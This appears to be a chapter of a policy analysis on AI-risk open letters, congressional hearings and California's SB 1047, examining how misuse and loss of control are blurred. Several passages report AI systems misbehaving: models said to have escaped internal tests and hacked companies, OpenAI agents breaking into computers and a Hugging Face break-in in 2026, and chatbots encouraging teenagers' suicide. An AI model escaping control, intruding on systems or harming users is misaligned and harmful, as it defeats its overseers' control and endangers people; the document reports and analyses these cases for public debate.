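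In the extinction statement, the signers declare that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, but they propose no legislation. They name an outcome without a mechanism, which is the first form of conflation. The comparisons also leave the mechanism open. A pandemic can start in an animal or in a laboratory, and a nuclear war needs people to start it, so neither is much of a model for machines acting on their own.

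Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, drafted the one-sentence warning about extinction from AI and gave reporters some of the mechanisms it left out. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that he told CBS MoneyWatch there were "numerous pathways" to such risks, including bioweapons made with AI. He therefore counted misuse among the causes from the first day, but few readers would have learned this from the warning itself.

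The signers included most of the people best placed to build such systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Executives from Microsoft signed, but Meta's did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the co-founders Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the coalition also included philosophers, economists, and nuclear, pandemic and climate scientists.

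These people have described a wide range of fears. Hinton had left Google earlier that month and told the *New York Times* that it was hard to see how anyone could keep bad actors from using AI for bad things. He also feared that machines would become more intelligent than people and take control. Amodei worried about both dangers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), he warned Congress in 2023 that AI could enable people to create bioweapons within two or three years. In 2025 he described Anthropic's main worry as "hardcore misuse in AI autonomy" that could threaten millions of lives. The phrase may be a slip for "misuse and AI autonomy", but as printed it merges the two dangers.

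The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction warning although he did not expect AI to cause extinction by any mechanism. He explained two days later that he considered AI a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, which people should take seriously without panicking. He said he had thought the statement meant the same thing, which is a natural reading, since few people expect a pandemic to kill everybody.

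### The alliance around superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

"Controllably" points to loss of control, but "safely" could cover any kind of harm. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed a dictator would be controllable, but people would disagree about whether it was safe. The condition of public support isn't tied to any particular kind of harm. It gives a veto to people who object to superintelligence because of their jobs or their faith, and who may have no opinion about whether engineers can align it.

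The statement's preamble, on the Future of Life Institute's website, lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment, and losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, followed by national security risks and possible human extinction. Trade unionists, libertarians, generals and alignment researchers can each find their own concern in that list.

The signers' names made headlines, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The article also mentions Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former White House strategist, who signed along with others from the populist right, including the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, also signed. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported more than 29,000 signatures in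 the first days. The statement's website later showed 71,390 and the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015, presumably because people kept signing.

The heads of the leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement but did not sign the call for a prohibition. Agreeing that extinction would be bad had not required them to change their plans, but the prohibition would have applied to a product that several of them had promised to build.

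Comments that signers published with the statement show how differently they understood it. Bengio took it to cover both misalignment and malicious use, and wanted scientists to work out how to build AI that can't harm people through either. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about technology companies that hook people on worthless content to sell advertising. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, Prince Harry said that AI should serve humanity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the statement as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense, although the signers had called for a "prohibition".

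Bannon's reasons are harder to establish. A few months earlier, he had helped mobilise opposition to a federal moratorium on state AI laws. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) recounts that he presented the moratorium as a giveaway to Silicon Valley. This complaint about corporate power is consistent with the statement, but it doesn't show whether he expects superintelligence to escape its makers' control or to give them too much power.

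### The statement against Anthropic

The fourth letter appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build such AI first while warning that it "could concentrate power and escape human control."

These two dangers differ in who controls the AI. If AI concentrates power, the people who control it can use it against everyone else, whereas nobody controls an AI that has escaped. One could lead to the other, for instance if a company seized power with a system it later lost control of, but people can easily fear only one of them. Because the letter joined the two with "and", people who feared either one could sign it.

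Most of the evidence concerns the company's conduct. According to Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers left out an earlier report in the Center's newsletter, *AISN #78*, that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped internal tests and hacked companies. That evidence about the behaviour of AI systems would have counted against OpenAI as well. The signers concede that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but single out Anthropic for trading on a reputation for safety.

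That allowed a wide range of people to sign. The statement's website lists Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face signed, along with several other advocates of open technology. So did Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the social effects of algorithms; the head of the Authors Guild; the climate campaigner Bill McKibben; and Joe Allen, a critic of transhumanism with a following on the populist right. Marcus signed again, and David Krueger, who dislikes the labels "accident" and "misuse", also signed. The names displayed do not include Hinton or Bengio. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signers by 24 November.

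Hendrycks told reporters that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company convinced that its own dominance serves the greater good. Verdon presumably doesn't object to fast progress towards self-improving AI, but he can object to one firm claiming the right to lead it.

The accusation that Anthropic lobbied for "self-serving regulation" is even more ambiguous, because people who think Anthropic wants too much regulation and people who think it wants too little can both endorse it. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar, had accused the company of "regulatory capture", by which he meant that it uses fear of AI to obtain rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply. The Center for AI Safety, in contrast, accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

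Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill shows how one proposal can attract both complaints. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, an existing federal proposal. He doubts it would be better than no bill, because it would override so much state law.

Anthropic replied that it wants a "race to the top on safety". A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company had tried to show that a developer can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to this vision. This is a better answer to the charge of hypocrisy than to the charge about power, since a company has to be near the front of a race to influence it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company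 most likely to "get everyone killed". Others in the safety movement still see a careful leader as the best available protection.

### Why organisers leave the mechanism out

Organisers have defended short texts mainly as a way to make private worries public. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its introduction to the extinction statement that people find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct text might help them do so. Hendrycks told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The Future of Life Institute wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. An opinion is common knowledge when people know that others hold it and that those others know this too. A researcher who privately fears superintelligence may keep quiet to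 avoid ridicule, but a public list shows her that others share the fear, and they know that she can see this.

Every claim added to an open letter reduces the number of people willing to sign it. The extinction statement might have lost the pandemic scientists if it had specified runaway AI, and some alignment researchers might have found it irrelevant if it had specified bioweapons. A proposal for a licensing law would have lost people who believed in the danger but distrusted the government.

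Critics reply that texts like the extinction statement hide the disagreements that matter most. Soon after the statement appeared, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued in a reply that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Their argument is close to the Argument from Human Frailty and has the same weakness, but they identify a real gap in the statement. A government that wanted to treat extinction as a priority couldn't tell from the text whether to restrict public access to AI or the laboratories' freedom to build it.

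Schneier's misunderstanding also supports the critics. He is a security expert, yet he signed the statement and was surprised by how the public read it, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that experts agree on anything specific. Politicians and journalists overstate what the signers claimed when they cite the statement as proof that experts expect machines to take over.

A second complaint is that these warnings help AI companies attract investment, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, argues that Anthropic has always paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to harm from current technology, such as a chatbot's everyday errors. The news report of her criticism also says that people have misused Anthropic's Claude chatbot in fraud schemes and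 attempts to create malware. Both the errors, which are malfunctions, and the fraud, which is misuse, are happening now. Someone can worry about them without doubting that a worse catastrophe is possible.

The suspicion of flattery is most plausible for the extinction statement, which the heads of three leading laboratories signed. It is less plausible for Hinton, who had left Google, or the climate scientists, who had nothing to sell. It hardly applies to the Statement on Superintelligence, whose demands would have stopped the laboratories' most ambitious work. Not all of the industry's friends think warnings help it. In Fortune's article on Sacks, a second critic, Baker, accused Amodei of feeding public hostility to AI, which has contributed to opposition to data centres. Even where a company benefits from a warning, that is a reason to check the warning rather than evidence that it is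 false.

Tran defends mixed alliances more generally with an argument from the historian Thomas Sugrue that an "unlikely coalition" needs shared stakes but not a shared ideology. In the 1940s, Black and white packinghouse workers in the United States overcame racial divisions that their employers had exploited, and together won better wages and conditions. The comparison works only in part, because the workers wanted the same thing from the same employers, while signers of the extinction statement agreed on a danger but not on what to do about it. The Statement on Superintelligence is closer to the packinghouse case because it contains a demand, although nobody has specified who would decide when scientific consensus had been reached.

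### What the alliances did next

No leading laboratory paused. Musk announced his AI company, xAI, less than four months after the pause letter. Tran notes that laboratories have released ever larger models since then, while governments responded with summits, statements and frameworks but few enforceable measures. The Future of Life Institute published policy recommendations in April 2023. In October it joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in a letter proposing three US policies, including licences for AI, to address both current and future harms. It isn't known how many of the 31,810 people who signed the pause letter would have supported those policies.

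The coalition behind the extinction statement split as soon as it faced a specific bill, California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI opposed it, although its chief executive had also signed the statement. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the amended bill guarded approval. The governor vetoed it. The following year, Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53, while other large companies opposed it.

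By 2026 some former co-signers were funding opposite sides in elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman as $25 million donors to a network of political committees that wants a single federal law to override state rules. Committees from the safety movement and from populist critics of AI spent $44.4 million on the midterm elections, while the technology industry's side spent $27.9 million. The Center for AI Safety then called Anthropic unsafe, three and a half years after Anthropic's leaders signed the center's warning.

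Laboratory staff kept signing letters. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in favour of controlling the pace of AI development. Although the signatories agreed that somebody should control the pace, their companies evidently continued to compete with each other.

The alliance around superintelligence has held together longer, partly because its focus has moved away from the technical danger. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute and dozens of other groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). These groups included the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. Campaigners for a pause in AI development also endorsed it. The Future of Life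 Institute's summary describes the danger as companies replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions, and machines that pursue their own goals are no longer the main concern. A teachers' union or a church can support this without having a view on alignment.

Whether the groups could agree on a law is less clear. Tran sees politicians who distrust the technology companies converging, but their proposals differ. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants audits of algorithms and copyright protection for artists, while Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, wants a tax on automation to compensate displaced workers. None of these measures would prohibit superintelligence. The alliance's clearest success, defeating the federal moratorium on state laws, came before the statement and required only shared opposition.

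The signers of the Anthropic statement have had little time to act together, and the text doesn't commit them to supporting a bill. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. Soares could support such a ban, but Verdon probably could not.

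Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, describe a debate within the safety movement over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible ones ahead. People who choose the second course have to decide which company to support, and for years many of them had chosen Anthropic.

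## Senate and House hearings since 2023

Unlike signing an open letter, testifying before Congress requires people to answer questions about what they mean. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who both signed the extinction statement, testified in 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. So did Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter. The subcommittee held six hearings on "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. Its chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, agreed on much of what they wanted, including a right for people to sue AI companies.

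### Three assumptions that senators shared with the industry

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all six hearings, which included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped short passages into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up.

Speakers at the hearings expressed three beliefs about AI. The first is that it will bring tremendous benefits. Altman hoped that future tools would help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but admitted that current ones could not. Leach found that senators tended to repeat such hopes without mentioning this limit. The second is that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle. Blumenthal thought a pause in development wasn't going to happen because companies were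 in a gold rush. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is that American companies build technology that carries American values, so holding them back helps China.

Leach did not code statements by whether they concerned misuse or misalignment, so the study can't show how often speakers mixed the two. Leach also writes as a critic, and regards much of the talk about future AI as industry hype that distracts from present harms such as scams, discrimination and pollution. The study overstates its case when it describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, since it lists eight of the 21 under industry alone and three more under industry and a second label, such as academia.

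The transcripts support Leach's reading only in part. Leach quotes Russell's estimate that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion as an example of faith in the benefits. But Russell immediately went on to cite Alan Turing's warning that machines would eventually take control, and compared humanity's response to an out-of-office reply to an email from approaching aliens. When Booker brought up the genie, Marcus answered that more genies would come from other bottles, such as self-improving machines. Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI down or limit the companies' power, but both supported an agency that could deny companies licences.

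Still, these beliefs make some remedies sound unreasonable, especially those for misalignment. Someone who thinks AI can't be stopped can still support laws against deepfakes or tests of whether AI models help people build weapons. That person will find it much harder to take seriously a proposal to wait until researchers know how to control the most powerful systems.

### What the witnesses feared and what they asked for

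The table covers the witnesses who spoke most directly about catastrophic risk.

| Witness | Danger named | Evidence offered | Remedy requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI (May 2023) | Misuse in elections and biology, models that copy themselves, and "significant harm to the world" with no mechanism | Tests on GPT-4, but mostly expectations about later models | An agency to license the most capable models, safety tests, independent audits |
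| Amodei, Anthropic (July 2023) | Mainly biological misuse, with autonomous systems as a later danger | A six-month study with biosecurity experts, projected two to three years ahead | A secure supply of chips, compulsory tests before release, money for research on testing |
| Bengio, Mila (July 2023) | Both misuse and misalignment | Progress that surprised leading researchers, and the lack of demonstrably safe methods | Licences, audits, safety research, defences against rogue AI |
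| Russell, Berkeley (July 2023) | Mainly loss of control | Social media algorithms that learned to manipulate people | An agency, a kill switch, compulsory recalls, a ban on algorithms that decide to kill |
| William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI (September 2024) | Both theft and misuse of models, and AGI that nobody can control | Security gaps seen from inside the company | Protection for whistleblowers, outside testing |
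| Helen Toner, formerly on OpenAI's board (September 2024) | AGI that some of its own builders think could cause extinction | What people inside the companies believe and plan | Disclosure rules, audits, protection for whistleblowers |

Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the July hearing shows that Amodei gave the most specific evidence. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and its experts found that the models of the day could supply some of this knowledge, "incompletely and unreliably", and Amodei expected models to supply all of it within two to three years. The senators had to take both the study and the projection largely on trust. The safeguards that several companies added in 2025 are consistent with his forecast, but they don't show that a novice could have carried out an attack.

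Russell instead cited algorithms that companies had trained to maximise clicks, which had learned to do so by manipulating users and polarising societies. This is a real case of misalignment, in which a system pursued a badly chosen goal. It does not show that people will lose control, because the companies could have switched the algorithms off at any time. In written testimony, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) reproduces, Russell asked how people could keep power forever over entities that will become more powerful than they are.

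Bengio drew the clearest distinction between intentional and unintentional harm, and gave the senators four things to regulate: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems are aligned, how intelligent they are, and how much they can do in the world. Limiting access mainly addresses misuse and improving alignment mainly addresses misalignment, while limiting intelligence or the power to act would reduce both. Bengio also estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely, but he gave the subcommittee no calculation to support this figure.

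Saunders's evidence also bears on both misuse and misalignment. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) reports that Saunders said security "was not prioritized" at OpenAI. Weak security makes it easier for a thief to steal a model and for a model to escape. At the same hearing, Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, wanted developers to work through the foreseeable uses and misuses of a system before building it, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, argued that voluntary self-regulation had failed. According to Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, the witnesses stressed that it wasn't too late to act, which contradicts the belief in inevitability that Leach found among senators.

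The only clear dispute over remedies came in May 2023, when Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and saw no need for a new agency. That approach suits misuse, because a law can forbid using AI to deceive voters, but it does little about loss of control, because no one is using a system that has escaped human control. Senator Mazie Hirono also objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard for regulators to sort tools by use.

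### Questions about one danger, answers about another

Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the May hearing records Blumenthal reading out Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, called the loss of jobs "my biggest nightmare", and asked what Altman's was. Altman talked about jobs and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as a tool rather than a creature.

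Blumenthal quoted a sentence about extinction, and Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered by talking about jobs. Marcus objected that unemployment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said that the industry might cause significant harm to the world and that this could happen in many ways, but he did not describe any of them. Blumenthal thanked him and moved on, so the subcommittee never learned whether Altman was more afraid of people misusing AI or of AI itself.

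In the second exchange, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI to kill everyone, intentionally or not. His concern was dangerous people, but Altman responded by proposing licensing and safety tests, including a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". Such a test would reveal little about what a berserk person could do with the model. Altman came closer to Kennedy's concern later, when Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should bring a model under the licensing rules. Altman named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

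Altman's reply to Hirono was clearer because it proposed a separate remedy for each of two dangers, which witnesses rarely do. Hirono had asked about fake images in elections and about licensing. Altman said that a labelling requirement would deal with the images and that licences were for the much more powerful systems to come.

In July the chairman, Blumenthal, instead treated a misuse risk as a misalignment risk. Amodei had described people using AI to carry out biological attacks. Blumenthal later said that the witnesses' accounts made him think of an AI that might "on its own" develop a pandemic virus, decide who should be president or poison Washington's water. Amodei's evidence was about the knowledge a model contains, and it gave no reason to expect a model to start a plague unprompted. Amodei did not correct Blumenthal but again separated the two risks. He expected biological misuse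 in two to three years and the risks of truly autonomous models somewhat later, and said that governments needed better ways to measure both.

In the same discussion, Russell moved from rogue AI to bad actors who might get around the controls. He proposed computers that refuse to run any program unless they can prove it is safe. The shift did no harm here, because such a computer would block a dangerous program no matter who or what had launched it. His recall rule also covered both problems, since a company would have to withdraw a system that broke into other computers or one that helped terrorists build a biological weapon. An AI system breaking into other computers sounded remote in 2023, but OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026.

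Amodei made the best case for putting the dangers under one law. He argued that each danger would need its own test, whether for misinformation, biological knowledge or a model's ability to replicate itself, but one compulsory testing system could include them all. Regulators could begin with a single test and add others as they learned more. Congress could then treat misuse and misalignment as different problems while creating only one institution.

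Campaigners were pleased with the July hearing. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed surprise at how much of it concerned existential risk. Aguirre (2023) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*. One sentence of the response attributed catastrophic risks to misuse, unintended consequences or misalignment, and asked for regulation to reduce them all.

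### Why fear of AI can justify a race

Slowing American companies down can look reckless if the danger is that a hostile state will use powerful AI against the United States, because the rival gains time. The obvious remedies are then to stay ahead, guard American models and deny the rival advanced chips. Which country builds the most powerful systems first matters much less if the danger is that nobody will be able to control them, and a race increases that danger by leaving less time for tests.

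The risk of misuse is a reason for the United States to race ahead on AI only when the feared user is a state that can build its own models. Terrorists can't build their own, so faster American progress may simply give them better ones to steal or download. A witness who warns about "bad actors" without saying which ones can therefore seem to support a race that would make some of them more dangerous.

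Amodei combined the two arguments in July 2023, when his first recommendation was to secure the whole supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the models on companies' servers. He said this would keep AI away from bad actors and give America "breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies without losing its lead. When Hawley asked what would happen if China invaded Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, Amodei urged the United States to build domestic chip plants faster. New plants would take perhaps five to seven years, but he said the frightening forms of misuse were only two to three years away and truly autonomous AI might not be much further off.

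Amodei's argument turned loss of control, usually a reason to slow down, into a reason to build chip plants faster. This is consistent if the government uses the lead to work on safety. But more chips also let American companies train more powerful models sooner, and Congress could adopt some of his recommendations without the others, paying for the chips but never requiring the tests. Altman's position in May had the same tension. He asked for licences, but the first danger he named in creating a new agency was that it might slow American industry so much that China would move ahead.

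The other two witnesses in July were less worried about China. Russell had visited the country a month earlier and thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. He said Chinese companies were mostly building inferior copies of American systems, and about 40 of the 50 start-ups honoured at one event sold mainly to the state security services. That assessment is out of date, since most of the capable open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese. In a June 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, Toner and two colleagues also rejected the idea that regulation would give China the lead.

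Bengio wanted to agree on safety rules with China but to develop defences against rogue AI only with allies. He also wanted several countries to run the laboratories working on those defences, in case one of the governments stopped being democratic. Unlike most speakers, he allowed that a friendly state might misuse AI.

China's cooperation is possible. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements from both countries. A Chinese standards committee had told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, replicate themselves or modify themselves. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which names both intentional misuse and unintended control problems. Wasil and Durgin chose illustrative statements and did not try to measure how common such views were. Public statements also don't show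 what either government would give up in a negotiation.

In 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King released a framework on AI risk. In one passage, they warn that foreign adversaries, terrorists and less sophisticated bad actors might use AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Every danger in that passage involves people misusing AI. This is a natural starting point for a bipartisan group, because even senators who have never thought about alignment already agree that terrorists shouldn't have such weapons.

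### Competition and chatbots in 2025

The House had discussed AI in terms of the national interest from the beginning. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of a House Science Committee hearing that June is titled "Advancing Innovation in the National Interest", and the witnesses included the head of the RAND Corporation and a venture capitalist. By 2025 competition had become a leading theme in the Senate too.

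In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Republican Ted Cruz, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Altman returned as a witness, along with executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. The main danger discussed was that the United States might lose the race, and the proposed remedies were chips, electricity and light regulation. Altman, who had told senators two years earlier that an agency should license powerful models, now said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. Asking for a licensing agency had become politically riskier, although misuse and misalignment were no less plausible than before.

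Loss of control came up again a month later, when the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked for strict export controls on chips and federal testing of powerful models, much as Amodei had in 2023. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, distinguished ordinary commercial and military competition from a race towards superintelligence, which could end with neither country in control. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with.

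That September, Hawley chaired a hearing before another Judiciary subcommittee, where parents described how their teenage children had killed themselves, or tried to harm themselves, after long conversations with chatbots. Their accounts involved no terrorist, foreign government or superintelligence. Nobody had set out to harm the children, so a chatbot that encourages suicide is misaligned by the definition used here, but the parents spoke of negligent design and companies that put profit first. They wanted companies to be liable and to protect minors. In May 2023, Marcus had told the Senate about a similar death as one item in a long list. In October 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to bar AI companions for minors.

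These three hearings took place before different committees, so they can't establish a trend. They do suggest why misalignment seldom comes up by name in Congress. It is described in terms that fit the hearing's topic, such as a national security risk when the topic is China or a product defect when the topic is children.

### The charge that the military has taken over "safety"

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that combining AI safety with national security has made military technology less safe. They accuse AI companies and safety organisations of using an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to speed military adoption of AI, while replacing established safety engineering with weaker methods.

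Their argument begins with the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed early methods of risk analysis. In Starr's account, experts in a democracy estimate how likely a technology is to kill people, and society decides how much of that risk to accept. Engineers must then show that a particular system, used for a particular purpose, stays within that limit. Safety equipment in the most demanding class must fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

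Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies have abandoned this order. The companies choose their own limits, often without numbers, and test general-purpose models on general tasks. They call the result a "safety case", an engineering term for a structured argument that one system is acceptably safe in one setting. A military buyer who sees the term may think that a model has met a standard that nobody has applied to it. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that the companies test for signs that a model might act on its own or that people might misuse it. Neither test shows whether a model that helps select targets will mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier when a soldier uses it as intended.

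This last criticism also points to a gap in the hearings. Google DeepMind classifies such an error as a mistake, rather than as misuse or misalignment. People debating whether to fear terrorists or runaway machines can easily overlook such mistakes.

Defenders of AI safety research have a good reply to part of the charge. Conventional safety engineering assumes that a system won't work against its operators, so tests for deception or escape have to be added. Khlaaf and Myers West call such autonomy speculative, a view that is harder to defend after the break-in at Hugging Face. Not everyone who warned the Senate about loss of control wanted faster military adoption. Russell asked for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill. He also held up nuclear engineering as a model, noting that regulators once required designers to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in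 10,000 years, and later tightened the limit to once in ten million years. Khlaaf and Myers West want something close to this for AI.

The charge is stronger against the argument that America must stay ahead to be safe. A company that makes this argument while selling models to the armed forces profits from both the push to stay ahead and the concern for safety. Khlaaf and Myers West add that hurried adoption could weaken the country it is meant to protect, because commercial models give attackers new ways into military systems. They cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned of "inherent security vulnerabilities" in commercial models and advised against using them in operations. Khlaaf and Myers West don't show that warnings about existential risk caused the military to adopt AI, and generals have long had other reasons to want better weapons.

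## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

While Congress was holding hearings, California's legislature tried to write a law to prevent AI catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Legislators who want to hold companies responsible for a harm have to define it more precisely than a witness at a hearing does.

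The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 computing operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required annual outside audits, protected whistleblowers and allowed the attorney general to sue. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence.

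### How the bill defined critical harm

The definition has four clauses. The weapons clause covers the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties. The cyberattack clause covers attacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it. The autonomy clause covers harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. A catch-all clause covers other harms of comparable severity.

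| Clause | Does it cover a person using a model to do harm? | Does it cover a model doing harm nobody asked for? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Yes, if the model caused or materially enabled the harm | Yes, because the clause doesn't specify who makes the weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, if the model attacks or gives precise instructions | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes, if someone starts an agent and leaves it to work alone | Yes, if the act would be a crime for a person |
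| Catch-all | Possibly | Possibly |

The autonomy clause comes closest to describing misalignment, but it depends on how closely people supervise the model, whatever they wanted it to do. It could cover both a gang that told an agent to empty bank accounts and then left it alone, and a company whose agent started emptying accounts unprompted. The version that legislators considered in June 2024 covered a model "autonomously" committing what would be a serious or violent felony. The final version replaced "autonomously" with "limited human oversight" and included many more crimes.

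The bill's rules on reporting incidents separated misuse from misalignment more clearly. They gave developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The first type of incident they listed was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which is close to a legal definition of misalignment. They also listed malicious use and the theft or escape of a model's weights.

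Elsewhere the bill's drafters did not separate misuse from misalignment. Their opening findings warned that AI "not properly subject to human controls" might be used to create new threats, with weapons of mass destruction as the main example. "Human controls" could mean laws that restrain users or the ability to restrain the AI itself. The bill's proposed nine-member board reserved one seat each for experts on weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and AI safety.

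### Why supporters talked about weapons

Supporters argued that models might soon help people kill on a large scale, and that competition gave developers a reason to skimp on precautions. Lawsuits after an attack wouldn't undo mass deaths, they said, and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. They therefore wanted California to require the largest developers to do what those companies already claimed to be doing.

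Anthropic gave the most specific forecast, quoted in Kohler's (2024) Carnegie Endowment commentary *All Eyes on Sacramento*, that serious misuse could arrive in as little as one to three years. The company based this view on its work with biodefence and cyber experts. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 1047, in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, as protection against cyberattacks on infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and "automated crime". "Automated crime" could mean crimes that people commit using machines or crimes that machines commit themselves.

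Loss of control was more prominent inside the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, opens with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies. The analysis calls the bill a strong framework against "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction." The committee's analysts also quoted the pause letter and the extinction statement. They thought it unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and noted that the bill applied to models about ten times larger than any that existed then.

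Some of the bill's most committed supporters shared that priority. The journalist Timothy Lee concluded that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety worried mainly about AI systems that develop their own agendas and disempower or kill people. Nobody surveyed the supporters, so it is unclear how many agreed with Hendrycks.

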